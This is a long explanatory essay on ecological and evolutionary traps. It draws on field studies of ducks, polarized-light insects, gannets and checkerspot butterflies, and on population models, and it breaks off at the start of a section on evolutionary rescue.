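# Can a civilization guided by its own values optimize itself into a trap?

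## What ecological and evolutionary traps are

An evolutionary trap occurs when rapid change makes organisms choose an option that lowers their fitness (their success in surviving and leaving descendants) although a better option is available. When the choice is about where to live, biologists call it an ecological trap. "Ecological trap" is the older term and goes back to a study of ducks.

### Ducks among gulls

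Dwernychuk and Boag (1972) spent three years following ducks that nested among gulls on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta. The gulls protected the duck eggs by keeping other egg-eating birds off the islands. They also stole some of the eggs themselves, but the thefts rose with the researchers' trapping and handling of the nesting ducks, and Dwernychuk and Boag estimated that more than 90% of the eggs would have hatched without the trapping. But the ducklings died, mostly in their first week, and more died where there were more gulls. Duckling survival fell to zero as the number of nesting gulls approached 500 pairs.

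Earlier records from the same lake show how the ducklings died. Vermeer (1968), in *Ecological Aspects of Ducks Nesting in High Densities Among Larids* (larids are gulls and terns), followed the two most common duck species on two of the islands in 1964. There, 26 of 29 gadwall clutches and 60 of 67 lesser scaup clutches hatched, but none of the ducklings lived to fly. The shores had no standing plants to hide in, and California gulls swallowed the ducklings as soon as they entered the water. Hatching success alone would have made these islands look like good duck habitat.

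Vermeer suspected that ducks nested there because ducklings imprint on the kind of colony they hatch in. He had a clue from another island in the lake. In 1964 common terns laid 21 clutches on one tip of that island, and two pairs of scaup and two of pintail nested beside them. The next year the terns left the tip, and the island had only one tern clutch, about 300 feet away. Two scaup and two pintail clutches appeared within 15 feet of it, and there were no other duck nests on the island. The numbers are tiny, but the ground can't easily explain why ducks nested near the terns in both years.

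In many places, "nest where the seabirds nest" is an excellent rule. *Predation risk associated with nesting in gull colonies by two Aythya species* describes an experiment in central Finland in which predators raided 98% of artificial duck nests outside gull colonies and 13% of those inside. The gulls were a small species. *Costs and benefits to Red-breasted Mergansers nesting in tern and gull colonies* found that merganser nests in a tern colony in New Brunswick were safer than nests outside any colony, while nests among large gulls were no safer. A colony is therefore a useful sign of safety, but its usefulness depends on which birds are in it.

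### Why animals go by signs

Biologists call such a sign a cue, meaning something an animal can perceive and use to make a choice because it has been associated with good outcomes in the past. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, point out that cues are usually only indirectly connected to what makes a choice beneficial. An animal has to choose before it can observe the conditions that determine its success, such as predators and food for its young, which may not become apparent until months later. Migratory birds are under particular pressure because they have little time to choose a breeding site, as *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains. A cue therefore has to be perceptible on arrival and predict later conditions.

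Fish farming in eastern Poland shows how one of those requirements can be met without the other. Grebes there breed on carp ponds because drainage and conversion to fish farms have removed nearly all the natural ponds. Some ponds are stocked with carp fry, which are about 3 mm long in spring and useless as food for adult grebes, but grow into good food by the time there are chicks to feed. Others are stocked with year-old fish. A fraction of these are small enough for an adult grebe to eat, so the pond looks well stocked in early spring. By summer the fish are too big for chicks and have also reduced the other prey. According to *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, food at the time of settling did not predict food for the brood, and the ponds with older fish worked as an ecological trap. The grebes judge the early food correctly, but it is no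 guide to later food when a farmer decides which fish go into the pond.

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, gave the general definition. When humans suddenly alter an environment, cues that were once reliable may no longer predict good outcomes, and organisms can become "trapped" by their evolved responses to those cues, so that they survive or reproduce less well. The same reasoning applies beyond habitat choice, because animals also rely on cues to decide when to migrate, whom to mate with, how many young to have and what to eat. Schlaepfer and colleagues therefore treated the ecological trap as one kind of evolutionary trap, a category that covers any decision about behavior or life history.

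National Geographic (2013) describes a Cuban tree frog that tried to swallow a Christmas light but eventually spat it out and survived. The same article describes caddis flies, which find water by the way its surface polarizes moonlight. Large glass windows polarize light similarly, and the flies sometimes cover the glass, mate and lay their eggs on it. Both animals make much the same error, but it does the frog very little harm, while the flies lose their offspring.

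Later authors put more emphasis on the better options an animal passes over. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, stress that animals can prefer the most dangerous resource even when better ones are available. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve the word "trap" for the most severe mismatches between cue and reward, in which the worst options carry the cues that used to mark the best. This emphasis seems right, because an animal with only bad options is unlucky, and different preferences wouldn't help it.

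### How a trap forms

Robertson and Hutto illustrate the possibilities with imaginary birds that judge habitat by shrub density. Suppose a restoration program plants shrubs in poor habitat until it looks like good habitat. The poor habitat is now more attractive but no better, and the birds settle in both equally. If the program plants shrubs well beyond the normal density, the birds will choose the poor habitat over the good one. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus.

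A trap can also form when an attractive option gets worse but still looks the same. For example, an insect-eating bird might settle where the leaves are fresh and green. If forest managers spray part of the forest, the leaves there stay green, but the insects the bird will need later in the season are gone. An option can also get worse and look better at the same time. In another scenario, the spray also makes the leaves glisten, so the sprayed stand looks like the best in the forest.

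These cases differ in how strongly the animal is misled. Let *a* be a habitat's attractiveness and *q* its quality, and let X be the worse habitat and Y the better one, so that *q*(X) < *q*(Y). In an **equal-preference trap**, *a*(X) = *a*(Y), so the animal is as likely to settle in one as in the other. In a **severe trap**, *a*(X) > *a*(Y), so the animal prefers the worse habitat. Robertson and Hutto expect severe traps to do more damage to populations. With equal preference, some animals still settle in the good habitat by chance, but a severe trap draws them away from it.

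In their example, spraying without the glisten creates only an equal-preference trap, because unsprayed stands with the same green leaves remain available. Their definitions imply that the extent of the spraying matters, though they do not discuss this. If managers sprayed every green stand and the duller forest next door kept its insects, the birds would still prefer green leaves and would now be in a severe trap, even though the sprayed stands had become no more attractive.

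### Sinks, mismatch and Goodhart's law

Animals often live in poor habitat because they have no choice. Ecologists call a habitat a sink when deaths there outnumber births and only immigration keeps the population going. A sink that animals prefer often counts as an ecological trap, but Fletcher and colleagues (2012) note that traps involve habitat choice, while sinks can exist without it.

The two are easy to confuse, since both can be full of animals. Robertson and Hutto do not accept density as a sign of preference. One study on their list describes older geese keeping young geese out of native habitat, so a count of the young geese on the farmland where they ended up would not show which habitat they preferred. Robertson and Hutto ask for evidence that animals prefer the suspect habitat or like both equally, a reasonable measure of fitness in each habitat, and evidence that fitness is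 lower in the suspect one. Researchers might infer preference from which sites fill first, where dominant individuals settle, which sites animals return to, or how little a site's numbers vary from year to year. The best evidence comes from an experiment that gives animals a free choice.

When animals move into a habitat can show whether it is a trap. *Detecting ecological traps in human-altered landscapes* (2023) explains this using longspurs, small prairie birds that nest in Montana on both native grassland and crop fields. The fields are a trap if the birds prefer them but raise fewer young there. If the birds do badly in the fields but move in late, once the native sites are occupied, the fields are only taking birds that the grassland had no room for.

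Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that others had cited as doing so, but only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference. Dwernychuk and Boag's study, which introduced the term, was not among the eight, so it fails the test that later biologists set for a trap. Vermeer's work on terns still makes it plausible that at least some of the ducks were choosing their neighbors.

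Direct harm is also different from a trap. Noonan, in the university lecture slides *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 1*, uses the example of the Cape vulture, which likes to forage from high perches and often dies on electricity towers. People also shoot and poison these vultures. Both kinds of death reduce the population, but only the tower deaths result from a preference that used to benefit the bird.

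Traps are a kind of **evolutionary mismatch**, which ProSocial World (2024) describes as a trait that evolved in one environment having a new, harmful effect in a later one. Mismatch is very common because genetic evolution always lags behind a changing environment, and it need not involve a decision. Human diet is the textbook case. Boise State University's *Evolutionary Mismatch* contrasts a past in which people walked kilometers for a handful of berries with supermarket aisles full of manufactured sugar and fat. A metabolism that stores the surplus is mismatched regardless of what the person prefers. Choosing sweets when better food is on the next shelf is closer to a trap, but one would still have to show that the choice reduces survival or the number of descendants.

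**Goodhart's law**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. Schools judged mainly by test scores begin to teach to the test, and the scores then reveal less about what the pupils know. This resembles a trap because in both cases someone relies on a stand-in for what matters, and the stand-in fails. Under Goodhart's law, pressure on the measure breaks the link between the stand-in and what it represents, whereas in a typical trap something external breaks that link and the animal's choices play no part. For example, the grebes' preference for ponds with fish did not cause farmers to stock year-old carp.

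Ecological traps and Goodhart failures overlap. A bird that always chooses the densest shrubs will end up in an abnormally dense planting because it picks the extreme, which is a Goodhart failure as much as a trap. Mimics and brood parasites, which Robertson and Hutto mention as other cases of deception, exploit a cue because some animal relies on it. This must be more common among people, since anyone who sells, campaigns or reports to a superior has a reason to learn which cues others rely on and supply them.

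### What a claim about a civilization has to specify

In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Lade and colleagues (2023) adapt the concept of an evolutionary trap to humanity as a whole and ask whether humanity's growing complexity and influence on the Earth system could become a trap. The term would cover nearly anything that people want and later regret if nobody had to identify the parts of the trap.

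One part is the cue that people or institutions actually use to choose, such as income, votes or a feeling of satisfaction, along with some reason to think it was once associated with something good. Another is the outcome that matters. Biologists use fitness, though even they find it awkward to apply. Robertson and Hutto warn that a loss in one season may lead to a gain over a lifetime, and at Miquelon Lake, hatching and fledging supported opposite conclusions about the same nests. Societies have no such ready standard, and choosing one is itself a problem.

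A case is a trap only if the organisms also had a better option available at the time. Otherwise, it is hardship. Which option is better can change. For one population of checkerspot butterflies, an introduced plant was the better food for as long as the plant lasted.

The last part of a trap is whatever prevents correction. Animals' inherited preferences change slowly, and Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population may shrink past a critical size before it adapts. A trap can also persist because it is small. Robertson and Hutto note that selection against the fatal preference is weak if most of the species lives elsewhere. This may have happened on the gull islands. If no duckling survived there in a typical year, the ducks that kept arriving had mostly hatched somewhere else, perhaps in colonies where nesting among seabirds succeeded. People can notice such harm and debate its cause,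 so anyone who says that a society is trapped has to explain what stops its members from acting on what they see.

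## Traps observed in wild animals

To establish that wild animals are in a trap, a biologist has to show that they prefer an option, that choosing it lowers their fitness, and that they passed up a better one. Robertson and Blumstein give wildlife managers essentially the same test in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*. Each part can take years of fieldwork, and some well-known cases fail one part.

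One such trap catches the red-backed shrike, an insect-eating songbird that winters in southern Africa and breeds in Europe, usually on farmland with scattered bushes. In southern Belgium it has also moved into the clearings that foresters leave when they fell blocks of planted spruce. Researchers mapped 118 possible territories across both habitats in winter, before any birds had arrived, then checked them in random order through three successive springs (*Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*). On average, males settled in the clearings more than three days earlier than on the farmland. Higher-quality males, judged by wing length and the size of the black face mask, also settled in the clearings earlier.

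Yet more of the nests on farmland produced at least one fledgling, and the broods there were larger and the nestlings in better condition. The pattern held in all three years, so a single bad season in the clearings can't explain it. Because the clearings filled first, the males that chose them could have had farmland instead. The researchers suggest that before there was farmland, shrikes may have lived in forest gaps opened by storms and fires. A clearing in a spruce plantation probably looks much like one of those gaps, which could explain the mistake.

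### Roads that look like water

Sunlight vibrates in every direction at right angles to its path. When it reflects off a smooth, dark surface, much of it becomes horizontally polarized, meaning that it vibrates horizontally. On land, water used to be the main source of this light. *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018) reports that all known insects that depend on fresh water have eyes that can detect it.

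This cue was very reliable until people began to build smooth, dark surfaces. Natural waters polarize about 30–80% of the light they reflect, while asphalt, glass buildings, cars and solar panels commonly polarize 95–100%. An insect that simply prefers stronger polarization will therefore choose a road over any pond, and the caddis flies that lay their eggs on windows are making the same mistake.

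Robertson and colleagues tested whether aquatic flies follow such a rule. On lawns beside five tributaries of the Hudson River, in New York State, they set out oil-filled trays painted white, black and three shades of grey. The white tray polarized 16% of the light it reflected, which is less than water does. The two paler greys, at 28% and 51%, polarized about as much as natural water, while the dark grey (87%) and the black (about 99%) polarized more. The researchers placed a row of five trays at 5, 10 and 50 meters from each river for two hours around sunset, and shuffled the trays every 20 minutes so that no shade kept the best position.

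The oil caught 6,720 flies from 12 families. All seven families common enough to analyze were more numerous on the more strongly polarizing trays, including those that polarized light more strongly than any natural water. However, biting midges and long-legged flies were slightly less common on the black trays, which polarized light most strongly, than on the dark grey ones. The effect of distance from the river varied by family. Black flies favored the dark trays most strongly close to the water, while biting midges and long-legged flies favored them more at 50 meters than at 5. Moving a car park back from a stream might therefore protect some species and expose others.

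Nobody needed to measure survival in this case, because the larvae of these flies need water and eggs laid on asphalt have none. A better option was a short flight away. The evidence is weaker because the flies chose between trays, not between a tray and the river. Each row of trays also sat on a sheet of black plastic, a strong polarizer that the researchers had put there to attract insects. The results show which surfaces flies prefer once they are nearby, but not how many a real road draws away from a real stream.

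*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* found that a bridge's lamps and road surface attract mayflies separately. The lamps draw them up to the bridge, and the asphalt polarizes the lamplight. The mayflies laid most of their eggs on the asphalt directly under the lamps, where the polarization was generally strongest, with the river right below them.

The evidence for dragonflies is mostly individual sightings. *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators* collects several, including pairs laying eggs on the metallic-green bonnet of a parked car and large numbers of dragonflies and damselflies in Swiss strawberry fields that farmers had covered with shiny black plastic. According to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, it is unclear how much dragonflies rely on polarization compared with other signs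 of water. Many other aquatic insects may rely on polarization alone. This would explain why adding white grid lines to a solar panel stops them from laying eggs there, even though the lines change only how the panel reflects light.

### Gannets and fishing boats

An adult mayfly lives too briefly to learn from its mistake. Gannets, which are large, long-lived seabirds, have time to learn, but *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) uses them as an example of how learning can lead an animal into a trap. A gannet that comes across a fishing boat finds fish it can eat with very little effort, so it learns to look for boats. The discarded fish is good enough for the adult but not for its chick. To escape the trap, the gannet would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it on every visit, which is unlikely according to the review.

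The best-known case concerns Cape gannets off South Africa, which normally dive for sardines and anchovies. Trawlers there fish for hake, a lean fish that lives too deep for gannets to reach, and throw the waste overboard. Kaplan (2008) reports in *Junk food for gannets* that David Grémillet's team analyzed what 444 of the birds regurgitated after feeding trips. From May to September, waste made up more than 70% of the diet. It has about half the energy of the gannets' natural prey, and the team estimated that chicks were getting 29% less energy than they needed. Pairs raised 0.69 chicks per nest in the 1980s, 0.42 in 2004–05 and 0.02 the following year.

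These numbers are terrible, but they don't show that the birds preferred the waste. Sardines and anchovies had become scarce, and gannets with chicks dived more often than gannets without. A bird doesn't need to dive for waste floating on the surface, so the parents were apparently trying hard to catch live fish and failing.

Tew Kai, Benhamou and colleagues (2013), in *Are Cape gannets dependent upon fishery waste?*, tracked 82 gannets over three breeding seasons in which natural prey was plentiful, moderate and very scarce, and compared the birds' movements with those of the fishing fleet. The gannets followed trawlers more than chance would predict only in 2005, the season with the least prey. Tracks from 2002 to 2010 showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Breeding birds sought out trawlers only when natural prey was scarce, and went back to natural prey when it returned.

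In a later study, *Radar detectors carried by Cape gannets reveal surprisingly few fishing vessel encounters*, Grémillet, Collet and colleagues (2019) expected the birds to seek out fishing boats in 2017, another bad year for sardines. They fitted 20 gannets with devices that detect ships' radar. Only five stayed near a vessel for long, and these visits took up less than 4% of the time the birds spent foraging. All 14 food samples from that season were saury, a fish that the local fleet doesn't catch. Saury contains 6.2 kilojoules of energy per gram, compared with 8.6 for sardine and 4.1 for hake. The hake fleet's catches had held steady, so there was probably as much waste to eat as before. The gannets passed it over for the higher-energy saury, and their chicks grew about as well as in any year on record.

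The evidence is only fourteen samples from two weeks of one season, but together with the earlier tracking it counts against the review's expectation that the birds would be unlikely to change their behavior. Gannets learn to feed at boats but stop when they can find better food.

Northern gannets on an island off Brittany are a similar case. In *Fishery discards do not compensate natural prey shortage in Northern gannets*, Le Bot, Lescroël and colleagues began with the hypothesis that the birds preferred discards and that discards sustained the colony. Over 12 years, the birds worked harder and were in poorer condition when they ate more discards. But discards rose from 14% of the diet in 2011 to 67% in 2015 while mackerel fell from 55% to 10%, so the birds seem to have been replacing food they had lost. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. As *Evidence of links between haematological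 condition and foraging behaviour in northern gannets* notes, an earlier finding that individual gannets in poor condition eat more discards could mean either that discards are bad food or that weaker birds end up eating them.

The gannets therefore fail the field test on two counts, since they don't prefer the waste and usually have nothing better when they eat it. They are suffering hardship, but their choice of nesting site may still be a trap. The sardines and anchovies moved to South Africa's eastern shores, while the gannets kept returning to their old colonies. Kaplan offers a plausible but unproven explanation, which is that the easy food near those colonies gives them less reason to move.

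### The checkerspots of Schneider's Meadow

Edith's checkerspot is a butterfly of western North America that needs warmth and rarely travels far. One isolated population lived around the edges of a meadow in Carson City, Nevada, where the females laid their eggs mainly on *Collinsia*, a small native annual. Cattle ranching then brought in ribwort plantain, a European weed. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes how the butterflies adapted to the plantain and became trapped.

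*Collinsia* dies early. A caterpillar that feeds for longer grows into a female with more eggs, but she lays them later, and more of her young starve when the plant withers. The butterflies had evolved to emerge so late that many of their offspring routinely starved. Caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain, but it stays green long enough for them to finish growing.

Researchers compared survival on plantain and *Collinsia* in four seasons during the 1980s, and it was higher on plantain every time. In 1982, 24% of the young on plantain lived to the second larval stage, compared with 4% on *Collinsia*. The butterflies did not have to adapt to plantain first. Newly hatched caterpillars brought in from nearby populations that had never encountered the plant survived on it as well as the local ones.

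The females' preferences took longer to change. To measure them, researchers placed a butterfly on each plant in turn and moved her before she could lay. They counted a plant as accepted if she curled her abdomen and extended her egg-laying organ for three seconds, and they counted her as preferring a plant if she accepted it and then rejected the other. In populations without plantain, no tested female preferred it, though about 20% accepted both plants equally. At Schneider's Meadow, about 7% preferred plantain in 1982 and about half did by 1990. In 2005 and 2007 every tested female preferred it, and in 2007 every caterpillar the researchers found was on plantain.

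This was evolution and not just habit. The researchers caught butterflies in 1983 and 1990 and raised their offspring on *Collinsia* in the laboratory. The 1990 offspring were significantly more inclined to choose plantain. The tester always knew what year it was, which could have biased the scoring. But an earlier experiment in which the tester did not know which butterflies were related found that preference was strongly inherited, so bias is unlikely to explain a change this large.

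In 1993, when the shift was only about half complete, Singer, Parmesan and their colleague Chris Thomas warned that butterflies that adapt to a human practice may come to depend on it, and that human practices can change faster than butterflies can evolve.

Cattle grazing ended in late 2005, after Harry Schneider died and the meadow changed hands. Until then, fewer than 10% of the plantains had taller vegetation around more than half of their circumference. By March 2007, grass had surrounded 96% of them. Researchers searched for eggs, caterpillars and adult butterflies in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 and found none.

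Singer and Parmesan think the grass killed the butterflies mainly by shading them. In the early afternoon, the places where females lay eggs were on average 13.4°C warmer than the surrounding air on exposed plantains, but only 6.0°C warmer on those in the grass. The grass also made the plants harder to find for egg-laying females and for caterpillars looking for food. But the temperatures were measured in May 2015, years after the extinction, and nobody observed the butterflies dying. The explanation relies on what happened to other warmth-loving butterflies, such as the large blue in Britain. That species died out after disease reduced the rabbits that had kept the grass short, and conservationists had to restore grazing before they could bring it back. The timing in Nevada makes the same explanation convincing, but it is still an inference.

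The bad period was also short. By 2008 the grass had used up the nutrients that fed its growth, and it surrounded only 19% of the plantains. The meadow was suitable for checkerspots again, but none were left there.

### Whether the old plant would have saved them

*Collinsia* had been there all along, mostly in the dry sagebrush around the meadow, where the grass did not take over. Even in 2007, taller plants surrounded only about a tenth of it. Singer and Parmesan conclude that the population would probably have survived if it had kept using *Collinsia* alongside plantain. *Collinsia* would then have been a **retained alternative**, an older option that part of a population still uses, or can still use, if the preferred one fails. They point out that other native insects have adopted introduced plants that were bad for them from the start and have not died out, because they also kept using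 their traditional plants.

Keeping a little of the old habit might not have been enough. Singer and Parmesan describe the population as still using both plants in 2002, but when researchers searched all the *Collinsia* that year, they found only three groups of caterpillars on it, compared with an estimated total of nearly 1,600 on plantain. Three groups could easily die out by chance, so the butterflies had probably lost most of their insurance several years before the cattle left, while the population was thriving.

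Sticking to *Collinsia* might have been no safer. In January 1988 the temperature in a nearby town fell to −25°C, with no snow to insulate the ground. Six years earlier, researchers had found 34 groups of eggs or caterpillars in 70 square meters of the meadow. In 1988 they found four in 20,000 square meters. The survivors were in a small, sheltered, south-facing area where no *Collinsia* grew, and their young fed on plantain and a less important native plant. Singer and Parmesan therefore think a population that used only *Collinsia* might have died out. They are cautious because the area also had nectar-rich flowers, which may have attracted adults that had grown up on *Collinsia* elsewhere.

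If they are right, plantain helped save the population in 1988 and then helped destroy it about twenty years later. Butterflies that used both plants would have had the best chance of surviving each time.

The same species went through a similar change in California, with a better outcome. At Rabbit Meadow the butterflies traditionally laid their eggs on a long-lived lousewort and avoided the local *Collinsia*, which withered too soon. From about 1967, loggers cleared patches of the forest. This killed the lousewort in the clearings, and the loggers' fires made the *Collinsia* there live longer. The butterflies in the clearings took up *Collinsia* and multiplied (Singer and Parmesan, 2019, *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*). After about twenty years they had disappeared from all the clearings. But butterflies in the unlogged patches between them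 were still using lousewort, and the network of populations went back to it.

At Rabbit Meadow, the old preference survived among butterflies in neighboring patches of forest because loggers had not cleared everything. Few of the butterflies in the clearings needed to keep that preference as long as others nearby did. Schneider's Meadow was a single isolated site, so once all its butterflies had changed, there was no neighboring population that still had the old preference.

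Rabbit Meadow also shows that a plant can be a good host even when the animals using it do badly. In an experiment there, eggs survived best when butterflies already adapted to *Collinsia* laid them in the clearings. The local females did worse because they tended to pick plants that were already withering. They had switched to *Collinsia* without evolving the ability to choose good specimens.

### The butterflies that came back

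In 2014, Singer and Parmesan returned to Schneider's Meadow to confirm that the checkerspots were extinct, but found nine webs full of caterpillars, all on *Collinsia*. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer recalls being horrified because the discovery seemed to ruin the story they were about to publish.

Nobody had expected butterflies to return so soon. The nearest known population of the subspecies was 37.7 km away, and in a study of another subspecies, butterflies spread at most 4.5 km in ten years. But a fire near that population in September 2012 had produced bigger, longer-lived *Collinsia*, and the butterflies there had multiplied. Some of them probably reached the meadow in 2013. Plantain still grows in the meadow, so the sequence could happen again if people brought back cattle and later removed them.

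The butterflies that Singer and Parmesan had studied since 1982 did not escape the trap, and they almost certainly left no descendants. The species survived because other populations had never made the change.

### A trap made of good choices

For more than twenty years, plantain was better for these butterflies' young, and natural selection increased the preference for it for that reason. Animals in a standard trap prefer the worse option. Singer and Parmesan note that the case fits no published definition of an ecological or evolutionary trap. Singer calls it an **eco-evolutionary trap**, in which a population adapts to a new and better resource, stops using the old one, and dies out when the new one fails.

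In the last two seasons, however, it does seem to have become an ordinary trap. In 2007 every tested female still preferred plantain, which by then was mostly deep in cool grass, while sunny *Collinsia* grew nearby. Robertson and Blumstein also attribute the extinction to an evolutionary trap. But nobody measured how well caterpillars would have done on *Collinsia* at the time.

But the label would not have worked as a warning. A biologist who applied the field test in 1990 would have found butterflies choosing the plant on which their young survived best and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test compares how well animals currently do on each option. The danger in 1990 was that the butterflies were losing their ability to use *Collinsia*, and that loss did them no harm until they needed the plant. Singer, Parmesan and Thomas could see the problem because they also asked who controlled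 the supply of plantain and how quickly that could change.

### How good the record is

Good evidence for traps of any kind has accumulated slowly. In 2006, Robertson and Hutto found so few adequate papers that they concluded ecological traps are rare in nature, difficult to detect, or both. They also warned that much of the literature cited in support of the idea "may be weak at best".

The most thorough count since then is Robertson and Blumstein's, from 2019. They collected papers that used the terms "ecological trap" or "evolutionary trap", along with every paper that cited or was cited by any of three central papers on the subject. Of the resulting 594 papers, 43 had adequate evidence on both preference and fitness, and together these covered 100 species.

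A search of this kind also picks up reviews and theoretical papers that were never meant to prove a particular case, so the count does not show that 93% of the literature failed. Robertson and Blumstein also counted only species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed, which leaves out most insects. Their count therefore probably underrepresents some of the clearest traps, such as those that polarized light creates.

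The 43 papers show that traps occur in many kinds of animal, but they can't show how common traps are, because biologists did not choose their species at random. About half of the trapped species were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of all birds, 20% of mammals and 41% of amphibians. Traps may be part of the reason these species are threatened, or biologists may spend more time on rare animals and so find more of their problems. Robertson and Blumstein leave both possibilities open. If the second explanation is right, traps in common species may be going unnoticed. A trap that destroys a population before anyone studies it will leave no record. Biologists know about the checkerspot extinction in such detail only because researchers had been counting the butterflies since the early 1980s.

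Long records like that are very unusual. Most field studies measure how much a trap harms animals over a short period and don't follow the population afterwards. Besides the checkerspots, Robertson and Blumstein name only one population that a trap is known to have wiped out. It was one of the last two populations of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard, a desert species, and it disappeared after people planted trees in its habitat that gave predators somewhere to perch. The evidence that traps can make whole populations collapse quickly comes almost entirely from simulations.

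## Models of when a trap destroys a population

Models can show how bad a trap has to be before it destroys a population, and what might prevent it, though they can't replace long field records. *When good animals love bad habitats* (2004) reported that, according to theory at the time, a trap would drive a local population extinct in most circumstances. Yet many species persist in landscapes that people have changed drastically. Later models suggest several reasons, and much depends on whether the animals' preferences can change.

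### How many animals a trap can take

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. Suppose a species has two habitats, a good one and a trap. An animal in the good habitat leaves an average of 1.2 successors a year, counting itself if it survives, and an animal in the trap leaves 0.6. If a share *p* of the animals choose the trap, the population multiplies each year by

1.2(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p* = 1.2 − 0.6*p*.

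This is less than 1, and the population shrinks, when *p* is greater than one third, meaning more than a third of the animals choose the trap. Up to that point, the surplus from the good habitat covers the losses in the trap, and the population can go on losing animals there indefinitely.

The share that chooses the trap depends on its size and its attractiveness. If the trap covers a fraction *A* of the land and is *k* times as attractive as the good habitat per unit area, then

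*p* = *kA* / (*kA* + 1 − *A*).

A trap that covers 10% of the land and is five times as attractive as the other habitat draws 0.5/1.4 of the animals, or about 36%, and the population shrinks by about 1% a year. If the animals had no preference, only 10% would end up in the trap and the population would grow by 14% a year. The trap would then have to cover more than a third of the land to make the population shrink, compared with about 9% when it is five times as attractive.

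The population in this example loses about 1.4% a year, so it takes nearly fifty years to halve. Over a three-year field study it would shrink by about 4%, which researchers could easily mistake for a run of slightly poor seasons.

### Why a large population can look safe

The example can also include crowding. The trap has room for only 100 animals, and every animal prefers it. The good habitat has unlimited room, but animals use it only when the trap is full. If there are *N* animals this year, and *N* is at least 100, next year's population is 0.6 × 100 + 1.2 × (*N* − 100), or 1.2*N* − 60.

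| Animals this year | In the trap | In good habitat | Animals next year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,140 | 1.14 |
| 400 | 100 | 300 | 420 | 1.05 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 180 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |

The population grows if it has more than 300 animals and collapses if it has fewer. At exactly 300, a third of the animals are in the trap, which is the same limit as before. But the share in the trap now rises as the population falls.

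A population of 1,000 is growing quickly, but nine in ten of its members are doing well only because they couldn't get into the habitat they prefer. If a hard winter kills 30% of a population of 400, the 280 survivors will die out, even though neither habitat has changed. The collapse starts slowly. A population of 290 loses only two animals in the first year but has fewer than 100 left after 17 years. By then every animal lives in the habitat it prefers, and the population shrinks by 40% a year.

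The limit rises with the size of the trap. If the trap grew from 100 places to 150, the population would need more than 450 animals to keep growing, so a population of 400 would begin to shrink.

An **Allee effect** is a fall in a population's growth rate as the population becomes small. It usually happens because animals have trouble finding mates or lose the protection of a group. Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, showed that a preference for the wrong habitat can also cause one.

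Their model is more realistic than the example because territories differ within each habitat. Each animal takes the vacant territory it judges best, so later arrivals have to accept worse ones. Habitat A starts out better than habitat B. Then A's productivity falls by a fixed percentage, but the animals keep judging it as before.

After a small fall, the population settles at nearly the size it would have reached if the animals had known about the change. After a larger one, it can settle at either a high or a low number, with a tipping point between them like the 300 in the example. After an even larger fall, the population dies out whatever its starting size. Habitat B is still intact, and if the animals had preferred it, more than half of the original population could have survived.

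Kokko and Sutherland then added chance. They simulated populations of about 1,000 animals for 200 years, with a 3% risk each year of a catastrophe that halved survival. When A's productivity fell by 35%, more than half of the populations that kept their old preferences died out, and only a tenth still had over 100 animals at the end. When it fell by 40%, about 90% died out. No population died out if its animals switched to the right preference immediately, and these populations typically ended with 400 to 600 animals. The outdated preference therefore caused the extinctions, because the loss of good territories alone only shrank the populations.

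These results depend on crowding to push animals out of the trap, but crowds can also attract animals. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, a field study from 2025, describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral, which they would normally avoid, because adults of their species are there. In that case, a larger population could draw newcomers into the trap instead of diverting them to better habitat.

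### Traps in a wider landscape

Most animals belong to networks of populations that exchange members. This movement might help by refilling places that a trap has emptied, but it might also spread the losses. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, simulated such networks in random landscapes of 3 to 50 patches. They turned some patches into traps by making them more attractive and reducing survival or fertility there, and compared each network's growth rate with and without the traps.

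Hale and colleagues kept the 2,688 landscapes in which the network would not have shrunk without traps. The traps reduced the growth rate by a median of about 45%. They reduced it most when they were common, attractive and very harmful to the individuals in them, which the researchers admit is what one would expect.

More surprisingly, mobility didn't protect animals. There was some evidence that species that travel far suffered more, perhaps because they come across more traps and fewer of their young stay in good patches. Species with high survival and fertility also lost more, since they had more to lose, though they may be better able to withstand the loss.

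In an earlier model of migratory songbirds, populations died out once traps made up more than 30% of the habitat. Hale and colleagues found no such threshold, but the two results may conflict less than they seem to, because they measured how much a network lost relative to the same network without traps. In the first worked example, growth also falls smoothly as more animals choose the trap. The threshold is the point where growth drops below 1, and a measure of relative loss wouldn't reveal it.

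In rare cases the traps increased growth, mainly when an attractive patch did little harm and lay in the middle of the network, where it served as a stepping stone between good patches. *Movement bias in asymmetric landscapes and its impact on population distribution* (2023) models animals that keep moving toward a favorite location after people have destroyed the habitat there. In this model, the population remains viable if the attraction is weak.

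### The race between decline and adaptation

In the models described so far, the animals never change how they choose. If their preferences can change, a population may survive through **evolutionary rescue**, which is adaptation fast enough to save a declining population from extinction.

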